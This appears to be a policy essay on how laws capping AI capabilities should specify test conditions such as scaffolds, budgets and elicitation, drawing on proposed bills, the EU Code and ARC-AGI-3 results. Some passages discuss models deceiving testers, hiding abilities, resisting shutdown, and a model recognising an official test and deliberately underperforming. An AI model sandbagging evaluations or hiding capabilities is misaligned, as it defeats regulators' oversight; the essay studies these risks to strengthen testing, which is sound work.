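The bill also bans systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Reason quotes as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system that shows any one of them is banned. Reason names two: automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. An earlier announcement by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also included systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban.

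None of these descriptions includes test conditions, though a system may have one of the traits under some conditions and not others. A model without a scaffold can't automate research, because it can't run an experiment. With a command line, a budget and many copies working in parallel, it may be able to do a large share of the work. Reason cites METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was being used in research and development. That acceleration depends on Anthropic's staff, computers and internal software as well as its models, so it would not measure how much the same model would speed up research elsewhere.

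Deception depends heavily on the prompt. Most capable chat models can bluff in a card game if the user asks them to. If that counts as the capacity to deceive humans, hardly any would be legal. If the law covers only deception that nobody requested, the tester needs prompts that leave the model free to be honest. A long search for the most deceptive behaviour would then measure the wrong thing.

Whether a system can modify its own functions depends on what counts as part of the system. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, models rewrote the scaffolds that ran them without changing their weights. They modified their own functions if the system includes the scaffold, but not if it includes only the weights. Under the broader definition, any coding agent that edits its own standing instructions also modifies its own functions.

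Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors' September press release supports this. It states that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call, but the ban on precursor traits is separate from the pause. The bill could still avoid outlawing current AI if the department set a demanding test for each trait. Without one, a single success under unusual conditions might be enough for a model to count as having the trait.

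A developer could also break the law before any official test took place. Roll Call reports that companies would submit plans to the department before development and get final approval before public deployment. A capability test fits naturally at final approval, when the model is finished, but the ban also covers the earlier stages of development and internal use.

The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so it would again need a rule about elicitation. A model may still have an ability that it no longer shows in response to ordinary prompts. In *The Elicitation Game*, only further training recovered the hidden coding ability of the more resistant models. If the department checked removal with prompts alone, it could approve a model whose dangerous capabilities somebody with the weights could soon restore.

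### Leaving the tests to a government programme

An earlier US bill, S. 2938, relies more on official testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Like the Sanders and Casar bill, it lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

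According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Act defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. A model can't work autonomously for long periods without a scaffold that keeps it running, and a test with a short time limit or a small context window could miss this ability. The definition concerns changes the AI makes to itself, while the Sanders and Casar summary is about what people could do to the system.

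The programme under S. 2938 would assess the potential for superintelligence and develop options for containment and oversight, including possible nationalisation. Meeting the bill's definition would not lead directly to a ban. Ambiguity in the definition would therefore do less immediate harm than in a criminal law, since officials could try several scaffolds and report all the results. The bill also treats hiding true capabilities as a form of "scheming behavior", which counts as an adverse incident. Investigating that requires elicitation, because a tester can't know that a model is hiding an ability without some evidence that it has the ability.

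A bill in the UK parliament has the same general aim. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the non-profit ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It is a private member's bill, and few of those become law.

### The European standard of effort

The EU describes how developers should test in more detail than these bills do. Its AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the specifics. Companies that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while others must do so another way. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining these providers.

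Appendix 3.2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, both to avoid underestimating a model and to reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers. These techniques include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and changing the scaffold, the tools and the computing power available during the test. The appendix sets a standard for how well the company tests, but no limit on the model's score.

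The appendix adds two requirements tied to foreseeable users. One is that the elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could realistically do. For a risk involving amateurs, meeting the general state of the art will usually require more than this. For one involving a government's hackers, the developer may be unable to match them, as Barnett and Thiergart warn.

Elicitation must also match the model's expected use, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. Expected use covers the products the company is planning or considering. It also covers products that others have built around similar models, if the company knows of them and can't rule out that its own model will be used similarly. OpenAI could not meet this requirement for Astra with the Standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold alone, because ChatGPT and Codex keep the model's reasoning and summarise old text. The requirement supports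 OpenAI's side of the argument with ARC Prize, at least for safety testing.

However, the Code does not contain a capability ceiling. Signatories set their own risk levels and decide, giving reasons, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code therefore guides the choice of conditions, c, but leaves the tasks and the limit largely to the company. A lawmaker could use the Code's elicitation standard in a ceiling but would still have to specify the tasks and the limit. The lawmaker would also need a way to determine what the state of the art was on a given date, which is a difficulty for any rule that refers to the best available scaffold.

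### What companies have promised

The three leading US developers published promises about elicitation in their safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that each company can revise. The promises described here come from the versions in force in mid-2025.

| Framework | How the company said it would test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Approximate what the expected adversary could get from the model, with the highest settings, versions that rarely refuse, and the best scaffolds then available |
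| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, May 2025 | Test models without the safety training that could hide an ability, and consider what realistic attackers could add through scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, February 2025 | Seek to give the model suitable scaffolds and other additions, so that the tests also cover systems people are likely to build with it |

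OpenAI and Anthropic based their test conditions on attackers, while Google DeepMind based its conditions on likely products. OpenAI's promise was the most specific about scaffolds, and it covered both which users to foresee and how much effort to make. Its tests also depended on the access the company planned to give, such as adding fine-tuning if it planned to release the weights. Google DeepMind's wording was looser, since a company can "seek" to use a suitable scaffold and fail.

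Such promises can become legally binding. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a framework contains a specific promise about elicitation, a regulator can compare it with the tests the developer ran. Vague promises are harder to break, so such a law may discourage companies from being precise unless it also sets a required level of detail.

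### One result under each kind of rule

Whether a model complies with a capability ceiling can depend on how the law words its test conditions. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in the original test and 71% with one attempt in the Project Naptime scaffold. If a law had set a ceiling of 50% and the developer had submitted the original result, the model would have appeared to be below the ceiling, although its result in the scaffold was above it.

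| Kind of rule | Whether the 5% result would be enough |
|---|---|
| Silent on conditions | Unclear, because the rule gives no reason to prefer either scaffold |
| Standard of effort | Yes, if the original test used the best methods known at the time; no, once Naptime was public |
| Tied to foreseeable users | No, if likely attackers could build or obtain a similar scaffold |
| Tied to possible modification | No, if adding the scaffold counts as an easy modification |

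A standard of effort governs the developer's conduct, so a developer who tested carefully but didn't think of anything like Naptime would have complied, even though the model could do far more than the test showed. Under a rule tied to possible modification, what matters is the model itself. If that scaffold was easy to build, the model was over the ceiling from the start, even if nobody knew. Such a rule protects the public better against abilities that a reasonable search would miss, but it can make a developer liable for a scaffold that nobody has written yet. A legislature could reduce that unfairness by having the model withdrawn from use without punishing the developer, and reserving criminal penalties for developers who ignored a known risk.

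## Can “best available scaffold” be defined?

A law that requires state-of-the-art testing, or that covers easy modifications, must define which scaffolds count. It can use "the best available scaffold" as the standard if it limits the set of scaffolds and states who could obtain them, by what date and at what price. Without those limits, a literal reading of the phrase would make every model illegal.

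### The literal reading

Let 𝓗 be the set of all scaffolds that anyone could write. If the tasks T and the other test conditions stay fixed, the literal reading gives model m the score

B(m) = max S(m, H, T), taken over every scaffold H in 𝓗.

Here S is the model's average score over many runs, so one lucky run doesn't count. The model is legal if B(m) ≤ X. A prosecutor needs to find only one scaffold that takes the model above X, while a developer would have to show that no scaffold does.

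"Scaffold" is the easiest of the three words to define. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes necessary and sufficient conditions for being one. Claude Code and SWE-agent meet them, while an autocomplete plugin for a code editor does not. By design, the paper does not rank the scaffolds it classifies, but "best" requires a ranking. There are five objections to "best" and "available". Each has a reply, though some replies change the definition.

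### Scaffolds that contain the answers

The ARC Prize Foundation released a scaffold that replays human solutions and scores 100% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The model contributes nothing, so any model would get the same score and exceed a ceiling that covers every scaffold. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists what appears to be the same scaffold at 95.3%, which would still put every model over any lower ceiling. Others could easily build their own version from the 342 step-by-step recordings ARC Prize has published of people playing these games.

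A rule admitting only scaffolds whose designers didn't know the tasks would be hard to enforce. The Foundation considers it impossible to ensure that designers make no use of the public games, and it points out that even the choice of tools can be tailored to the test. A regulator therefore needs checks that work regardless of what the designers knew.

A regulator can check a scaffold by running it on held-out tasks. The replay scaffold has no recordings of the semi-private games, so it would score close to zero on them. ARC Prize uses this check when it verifies an outside team's result, but it allows a 15-point gap between public and semi-private scores, which is too loose for a legal ceiling. A scaffold with hints about the public games could raise a model's public score from 50% to 64% while its semi-private score stayed at 50%. The result would pass the check and put the model over a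 60% ceiling, so the regulator should count only the held-out score.

Held-out tasks don't reveal a scaffold that contains no answers but supplies much of the skill. For example, a program that maps each board, works out what every key does and searches for the shortest route would help on new games too. To detect this, the tester can keep the scaffold and swap in a much weaker model. If the score drops only from 80% to 75%, most of it comes from the scaffold. If it drops to 10%, the scaffold needs a capable model. ComtradeBench would have failed this check, since a script with no model scored within a point of the best models.

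The weaker-model test also helps a lawmaker estimate what a ban would achieve. If a weak, legal model reaches 75% in the same scaffold, banning the stronger model does little to stop people from getting that ability.

The test is harder to run when a model writes part of its own scaffold. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small model, write programs that blocked illegal moves in 145 text games. With these programs, Flash outperformed the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro. For 16 single-player games, Flash wrote programs that chose every move without calling a model, and these earned a higher average reward than Gemini-2.5-Pro or GPT-5.2-High. Because Flash wrote them, they are evidence of what it can do when it gets feedback from the games. But if a tester treated them as the scaffold, replacing the model would not change the score, so the score would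 seem unrelated to any model's ability.

The weaker model should therefore start with the scaffold as it was before the tested model began work. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, Astra wrote a maze solver for the game tu93, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. A weaker model that was given those files might finish the game because of Astra's work.

A scaffold could contain answers even if the weaker model scores low with it, because the solutions may be in a shorthand that only a strong model can follow. Only the held-out tasks would expose this, so a regulator needs both checks. The law would also have to state how far the score must fall with the weaker model, because the test has no natural cut-off.

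### Where "general-purpose" begins

A law could try to exclude rigged scaffolds by admitting only general-purpose ones, but experts disagree about which those are. On 25 March 2026, the day ARC-AGI-3 came out, the company Symbolica announced that its Agentica software, running Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 36.08% on the public games. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the software passed 113 of 182 levels and completed 7 of the 25 games for $1,005.

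A user called lairv, who started the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, noted that Symbolica's team said the scaffold wasn't specific to the test. François Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

Someone who worked on early versions of Agentica, but not on the ARC-AGI-3 entry, offered a defence that explains the disagreement. Agentica is a general kit for connecting an agent to other software, but each program needs its own connection and its own instructions for using it well. Symbolica's claim was therefore true of the kit and Chollet's of the prompts.

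Symbolica's scores ranged from 97.6% on one game to 0.2% on BP35, which suggests that the prompts didn't contain solutions. But the design suited games whose rules the player has to discover. According to Fox and colleagues, a main agent delegated work to four others, called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver, which all updated a shared database of hypotheses and findings.

Another user in the thread complained that ARC Prize had never defined which scaffolds were valid. Chollet was clearer in a later response to OpenAI, which The Decoder reported. He ruled out scaffolds that were made for the test or contained knowledge of its format, and allowed general settings available to all API users.

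Chollet's line depends on a scaffold's purpose, its contents and who can use it, which can conflict. ARC Prize made its own Standard scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, and in the prompt it tells the model that it is playing a game and that its final action will be executed. On a strict reading, that is knowledge of the format. PRO-LONG also has to handle the ARC-AGI-3 format to record each board. Yet Fox and colleagues report that the same method helped agents in NetHack, a very different dungeon game, score up to 2.2 times as high as the same coding agent without the log.

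A later result raises the same problem. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports Claude Opus 5's score on the 25 public games and credits it to the same scaffold that developers use in their products. The published code also contains parts written for the games, such as a program that saves the latest board to a file, and tools that follow PRO-LONG's design.

The best reply is that a legal term can work without a precise boundary. Courts apply words like "reasonable" every day. ARC Prize admits a method to its community list if it "should plausibly work on tasks or games it has never seen", and excludes answer keys and lookup tables. A regulator could test this directly by running the scaffold on unrelated tests. A scaffold that adds 30 points on puzzle games and nothing anywhere else is specific, while one that adds 15 points on both puzzle games and office work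 is fairly general. The regulator would still need to set a cut-off for cases in between.

A safety law may not need the word "general-purpose". Chollet's line follows from the purpose of ARC-AGI-3, since The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that he thinks a general intelligence shouldn't need handmade help. But a criminal who wants working exploits would use a scaffold built only to find them. If the ceiling is about hacking, the tester should use such a scaffold too, provided it contains no answers to the test. Whether the scaffold is general-purpose matters only if the law is about general ability, as the Sanders and Casar bill is.

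### What a search can't prove

A search for scaffolds can find the best score so far, but even a long search with a better method can't show that no higher score is possible. Search methods are improving, which can raise the best known score. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), for example, a coding agent can consult the source code, scores and run records of every earlier candidate before it proposes the next one.

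Combinations of scaffolds make the maximum even harder to find. Suppose two scaffolds each solve a different half of the tasks, so both score 50%. A third scaffold that sends each task to whichever of the two solves it would score 100%, and it also belongs to 𝓗 under the literal reading. With ten scaffolds and 100 tasks, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign tasks to scaffolds.

There is evidence for this possibility. Hardy and colleagues found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without improving its overall score. They estimated an 84% probability that performance on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. A real scaffold would have to guess which approach suits a new task, so it would gain less than the perfect dispatcher in the example. Some already try this, including MemoHarness, which adapts its settings to each test case, according to *SoL-Pi*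 (2026).

"Best" is also ambiguous if token use matters. *SoL-Pi* searches for scaffold changes that save tokens without hurting performance. Meta-Harness keeps a range of candidates because the most accurate scaffold may not be the one that uses the least text. With a tight token budget, a scaffold that uses fewer tokens may even score higher.

The law could instead use the maximum over a finite list of scaffolds, which a tester can measure. It would then cover the best listed scaffold, not the best possible one. The lack of proof that a scaffold is the best also matters only for models that appear to be under the ceiling. Once one admissible scaffold has taken a model over it, nobody needs to know whether another would score higher. Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The government could prove a violation without finding the maximum, but no developer could prove compliance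 with a literal "best available scaffold" rule.

### Different models, different scaffolds

No single scaffold is best for every model. Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with the strongest public alternative for each of several models on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, using the same scoring rules. With Claude Opus 4.6, PRO-LONG scored 42.4%, higher than the 39.0% for Symbolica's scaffold. With GPT-5.5, it scored 41.2%, lower than the 45.1% for Rodionov's WorldModeler scaffold. It also scored slightly lower than a scaffold called Schema with Claude Fable 5.

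These leads are small, and the results for Symbolica's scaffold and WorldModeler come from one run per game. Fox and colleagues also compared each rival scaffold only on the models its makers had used, so WorldModeler might have won with Opus 4.6 too. A change in the ranking of models also doesn't prove that they need different scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues, who argue for disclosing scaffolds, found that changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons, yet all three models did best in the full scaffold. Their paper cites a clearer case, in which a scaffold tuned around one model scored lower with another.

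This is a good objection to naming one scaffold in a statute, but a weaker one to using a maximum, because B(m) already allows a different scaffold for each model. Using a maximum does require the tester to run every model in several scaffolds.

A developer that publishes a scaffold well suited to its model may raise the model's official score. A developer whose model is just under the ceiling would therefore have an incentive to keep its best scaffold private, unless the law required it to give the scaffold to the tester.

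### Available to whom, when and at what price

ARC Prize's community list shows how quickly the best available score can change. The table gives each 2026 entry that set a new record on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, except the replay of human solutions.

| Date | Scaffold | Score | Listed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Read-Grep-Bash Agent | 50.2% | None given |
| 18 May | Vision – Continual Learning v1 | 63.1% | $4,788 |
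| 1 July | OPINE-World | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| 9 July | NOOA | 85.1% | $332 |
| 15 July | baseline1 | 99.0% | $400 |
| 19 July | Retrodict | 99.9% | $654 |
| 29 July | Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 |

The teams reported these scores themselves. They also didn't all use the same model, so better models probably account for part of the rise. The best available score depends on the budget as well as the date. As of 8 July, the best entry with a listed cost under $500 had scored 19.8%. NOOA's entry the next day scored 85.1% for $332, so under a law with a $500 budget, the best available score would have risen by 65 points in one day.

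Availability also depends on who wants to use the scaffold. Strands Agents notes that NVIDIA reached 100% with Claude Opus 5 in a scaffold called AVO, and presents its own public code as a key difference. If NVIDIA kept AVO's code private, only NVIDIA could use it, and the best available score for the same model depended on who was testing it.

An unchanged model can therefore become illegal. Claude Opus 5 averaged 40% with scaffolds it wrote itself and reached 100% in Tycho. Under a 60% ceiling, it would be legal while its own scaffolds were the best available and become illegal once somebody published a scaffold like Tycho. The developer may have had no part in building the new scaffold and no way to stop its release.

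A law can at least specify the date, buyer and price. ARC Prize's testing policy sets such limits for outside teams that want a verified score. The full system must be open source, any outside service it calls must be on sale to the public, running costs can't exceed $10,000, and a run must finish within 12 hours. These limits suit a public competition but would be wrong for a ceiling aimed at foreign intelligence agencies, whose scaffolds aren't open source and whose budgets are much larger.

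Fixing the date makes the rule predictable, but the answer can still change at the next date. Similar changes happen under other safety laws. A regulator can recall a car for a fault discovered after it was sold, even though the car itself hasn't changed. The comparison is weaker when a new scaffold adds an ability instead of revealing one the model already had, which is another reason to run the weaker-model test.

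### What emissions law does with similar words

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive, adopted in 2010, makes permits for large industrial sites depend on "best available techniques". It defines the three words separately.

| Word | Meaning in the Directive, in brief | Nearest equivalent for a capability ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | The technology, and how people design, build, maintain, operate and decommission the site | The scaffold and the settings that go with it |
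| Available | Developed on a scale that makes it economically and technically viable in the industry, and reasonably accessible to the operator | Obtainable by a stated group of people by a stated date within a stated budget |
| Best | Most effective at achieving a high general level of protection for the environment as a whole | Highest score on held-out tasks |

The Directive also sets up a standing process in which governments, companies and environmental groups exchange information, and the European Commission publishes a reference document for each industry. The Commission aims to revise each document within eight years. When new conclusions about the best techniques come out, authorities generally have four years to review existing permits and make sites comply. They can allow weaker emission limits if the costs of compliance would be disproportionate to the environmental benefits.

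Several parts of this approach carry over to scaffolds. Under the Directive, experts agree on the best technique that firms can realistically use and record it in a dated document. They don't have to prove that no better technique could exist. The definition of availability includes cost and access. Existing sites also get time to adapt, and it would be sensible to give the same to a model that becomes illegal because of someone else's software.

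The comparison with emissions law fails because the best technique serves a different purpose there. A better technique, such as a better filter, shows how low a site's emissions could be, which helps the authority set the limit, X. The authority can then measure the emissions directly. With a capability ceiling, the legislature has already set X, and the scaffold is part of the measurement, so a better scaffold makes a model look more capable.

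The incentives also differ. A company that sells pollution filters wants the reference document to include its product, while a developer near the ceiling would prefer the official list to leave out any scaffold that raises its model's score. Factory owners can also have reasons to play down a technique, usually the cost of installing it, but its suppliers will argue for it. Rival developers, academics and software companies such as Strands Agents could do the same for scaffolds.

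"Available" also needs a different test. The Directive defines it by what is viable for an industry, which makes sense when every site has to comply. A safety ceiling has to account for the most capable person the law is meant to stop, who may be willing to spend far more than a normal business would.

The timetable is too slow. The best listed score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 50.2% to 100% in less than five months. An eight-year cycle would miss many generations of scaffolds, and a four-year transition could outlast a model's commercial life. A capability regulator would need a list it can update within weeks and a much shorter compliance period.

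### Five workable substitutes

Each of these substitutes gives up part of the literal definition to get a rule that somebody can apply.

| Substitute | When a model is legal |
|---|---|
| Reference scaffold | It scores no more than X in one named scaffold |
| Fixed score plus a margin | Its score in the named scaffold, plus d points, is no more than X |
| System as deployed | The product that the seller offers scores no more than X |
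| Standard of effort | A tester who made the required effort found no score above X |
| Registered set | Its best score among officially listed scaffolds, at a stated date and budget, is no more than X |

A reference scaffold is the cheapest and most predictable option. A developer can run it before release and know roughly how the model compares with the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues support using one locked scaffold for some comparisons but warn that its design will interact with particular models' properties. It can also disadvantage a model in ways that are easy to miss. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. For coding, where good scaffolds mostly give similar scores, a reference scaffold may be enough for models well below the ceiling.

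A margin lowers the limit in the reference scaffold to allow for better scaffolds. If the ceiling is 80% and another good scaffold typically adds up to 5 points, the limit becomes 75%. The limit has to be much lower where scaffolds raise scores more. On ARC-AGI-3, a margin that covered GPT-6 Astra's 37-point gain from memory features would lower the limit to 43%, and one that covered Claude Opus 5's 60-point gain from Tycho would lower it to 20%. A margin that large would ban many models that don't get close to 80% with any known scaffold.

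Testing the system as deployed avoids most of the five objections, because the seller has already chosen the scaffold. It also suits what current tests measure well. On the nine tests of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of rankings between 0.935 and 0.994 for combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves. (These figures are for rankings, not for the scores that a ceiling depends on.)

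This substitute is right for a law about products but poor for a law about what others could build. A company could sell a weak assistant while also selling direct access to the same model, and customers could add their own scaffolds to it. With open weights, there may be no single deployed system to test.

A standard of effort, like the EU Code's, adapts best to new methods, because the tester must keep up with them even if nobody has updated an official list. However, it doesn't determine a single score. Two careful teams could try different scaffolds and get 55% and 65%, and a court would have to decide which result to use in judging whether the model exceeds a 60% ceiling. That is a serious weakness in a criminal ban, but the standard is useful as a duty on developers and official testers alongside a more exact rule.

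The registered set comes closest to defining "the best available scaffold". It has a maximum score that a tester can measure. It allows each model a different best scaffold and makes the date and budget explicit. The regulator would add a scaffold to the set only after checking it on held-out tasks and with a weaker model.

The cost seems manageable for one test. ARC Prize lists prices for 12 ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds, and one run of each cost about $38,700 in total. A limit of $5,000 per run would have excluded two and cut the total to about $15,400 without losing any of the top scores. A regulator would pay more, because it would need repeated runs, models have different prices, and a ceiling might cover several tests.

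A registered set works only if people submit good scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues warn that disclosure alone may not stop developers from choosing scaffolds strategically. A developer whose model is near the ceiling might submit nothing, while a competitor might submit a scaffold designed to push that model over it. The competitor's submission is legitimate if the scaffold passes the checks and others can obtain it, because it then shows a real ability. The larger risk is that some scaffolds are never submitted, such as those a developer uses only internally. The regulator could require developers to hand these over, but it would still miss scaffolds that criminals and governments keep secret.

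## Writing test conditions into a capability ceiling

Suppose a law said only that "no model may score above 80%", and a court had to apply it to GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores. All six of Astra's scores with the Standard scaffold are below 80%, and all six with the Provider Adapter are above it. Nobody has proposed this test as a legal line, and ARC Prize doesn't regard even a perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence.

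### One sentence, several verdicts

| Reading of the rule | Score that counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scaffold, best effort setting | 62.7% | Permitted |
| Provider Adapter, any effort setting | At least 96.7% | Prohibited |
| Highest published score | 99.9% | Prohibited |
| Average of the 12 published scores | 71.5% | Permitted |
| Product as sold, with OpenAI's memory features | Probably close to the Provider Adapter scores | Probably prohibited |
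| Provider Adapter, stopped after $10,000 | About 57% | Permitted |

The last reading combines two rules from ARC Prize, whose testing policy caps a run at $10,000 and whose *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as incorrect. Astra's cheapest run with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332. If every game had cost the same, $10,000 would have paid for 58% of them, and the score would have been about 57%. A tester who ran the cheapest games first would have finished more, so the order of the games could change the verdict.

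If the law counted the best of four attempts at each game, nobody could say whether Astra complied with it when using the Standard scaffold, because ARC Prize ran each combination only once.

Other models would raise the same question. On ARC Prize's list of results up to 20 November, six entries are above 80%, and the next highest is Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%. The list doesn't name the scaffold, so a regulator couldn't tell whether a better one would put Sonnet 5.5 over the ceiling.

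### What the rule has to fix

The law must first specify what it governs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends evaluating the intended model, prompt and scaffold together, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI at the point of use, finds a similar preference for the deployed system in recent proposals. Evaluating the product is sensible for safety scores, the subject of *Safety Under Scaffolding*. But a ceiling on dangerous abilities needs to cover the model with any scaffold its users could obtain, because they may have direct access to the model.

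The token budget can't be the same for every test. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI is therefore trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking where extra computing stops improving scores. However, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the test protocol may have caused a score to level off. For example, a scaffold that ends the run at the first answer gives the model no chance to use a larger budget.

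The rule must also state the version number of the tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed. A gain that large could take an unchanged model from 70% to 82%.

The defaults below are for a ceiling aimed at misuse. "Users of concern" are the people whose misuse the law is meant to prevent.

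| Condition | Default | Reason | Error if left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object governed | The model, with any scaffold its users could obtain | Users can replace the seller's scaffold | A weak product gets a strong model approved |
| Prompt | A published prompt, plus versions tuned on separate tasks | One wording may suit some models badly | A misunderstanding looks like inability |
| Reasoning effort | Every setting, then a fresh run at the best | Maximum effort isn't always best | The developer reports a weak setting |
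| Tools | Those available to users of concern, with answers blocked and logs checked | Attackers have command lines and search engines | Missing tools lower the score, or leaked answers raise it |
| Machine resources | Enough that adding more doesn't change the score | Shortages end runs early | Crashes look like inability |
| Admissible scaffolds | A registered set, including the developer's own | Different models may need different scaffolds | The same model is both legal and illegal |
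| Attempts and selector | Average of three runs, plus pass@k if users can recognise success | Some attackers can retry cheaply | One lucky run decides, or the score ignores retries |
| Budget | The point where scores level off, or the most that users of concern could spend, if lower | Small budgets cut off long tasks | Unfinished work looks like inability |
| Search effort | A written stopping rule, with more work near the ceiling | Searching longer can find higher scores | The developer stops while the score is low |
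| Who searches | An official tester, with access to the developer's methods | The developer benefits from a low score | The developer controls its own result |
| Held-out tasks | Several hundred, with a version number | Developers can train on known tasks | Memorised answers count as ability |
| Test date | A stated date and an expiry date | Scaffolds and prices change | Nobody knows whether a later scaffold counts |

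Several of these test conditions could alone decide whether a model is legal. For example, under an 80% ceiling, Opus 4.8 would go from illegal to legal if the test blocked access to existing fixes, as Cursor did on SWE-bench Pro.

The regulator also needs a full description of each registered scaffold. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. It would record details such as retry rules, what the scaffold keeps in memory and when a person must approve an action.

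### How a fixed test is gamed

Once a regulator publishes every condition, a developer knows exactly what to prepare for. Car makers had the same advantage with laboratory emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected when a diesel car was being tested and turned on the full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

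The laboratory test was a poor guide to road emissions across Europe too. *Clean Mobility*, a European Commission question-and-answer paper, reports that diesel cars passing the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre emitted an average of 700 to 800 on the road. The Commission had begun work on a road test before the scandal. It set up a working group in January 2011, according to the recitals of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016).

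Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass both a laboratory test and a road test with portable measuring equipment. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports that the Centre road-tested about 90 cars approved under the new rules and all met the road limits, whereas most of the older diesels it tested had emitted far more than their laboratory limits. The road test still specifies permitted ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, but a car that is clean only on one laboratory cycle will probably fail it.

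A developer could lower its model's score on a capability test by training the model to do poorly in the official scaffold, or by giving the tester a weaker version than customers get. The model might also recognise the test and deliberately underperform. A regulator can make this harder by choosing the scaffold, prompt wording and tasks at random from approved sets shortly before the run. It can also buy access anonymously and test the version customers get, much as the Joint Research Centre tests cars already on the market. If the purchased version scores higher than the one the developer submitted, and repeated runs confirm the difference, the regulator has reason to investigate.

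Random variation tests a model under ordinary conditions, as a road test does for a car. But a criminal may build a scaffold that no ordinary user would, so the regulator also needs people to search for better scaffolds.

### An open challenge

In 2024 UK AISI offered to buy or license outsiders' scaffolds that improved agents' performance, so that its tests wouldn't underestimate models. ARC Prize has a permanent community leaderboard to which anyone can submit a scaffold. It reviews each entry lightly and verifies only a few exceptional ones.

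A legal challenge would need stricter checks. Outsiders would submit scaffold code, and the regulator would run it on tasks the submitters never see, then repeat the run with a weaker model. If a scaffold repeatedly took an approved model over the ceiling, the regulator would reopen the decision and pay the submitter.

A team with unlimited submissions could gradually learn about the held-out tasks by keeping whichever changes raised its score. ARC Prize tells developers that its official evaluations are for assessing a model's performance, not for improving it step by step. A regulator could allow each team a few entries a year and report only whether the model exceeded the ceiling. Tasks may also leak when they are sent to a developer's servers. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain any data, but it still expects some leakage and replaces its tests about once a year. A public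 body could run the tasks itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

If the ceiling covers hacking or weapons, publishing the best-performing scaffold can be dangerous because it would give the scaffold to the people the law is meant to stop. The regulator should keep such a scaffold confidential but let the affected developer examine it, so that the developer can contest the result.

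### A model clause

A short clause could read as follows. The figures are illustrative, and "the official test" should measure the ability that the law is meant to limit.

> 1. Nobody may supply a covered model without a current finding that it is under the capability ceiling.
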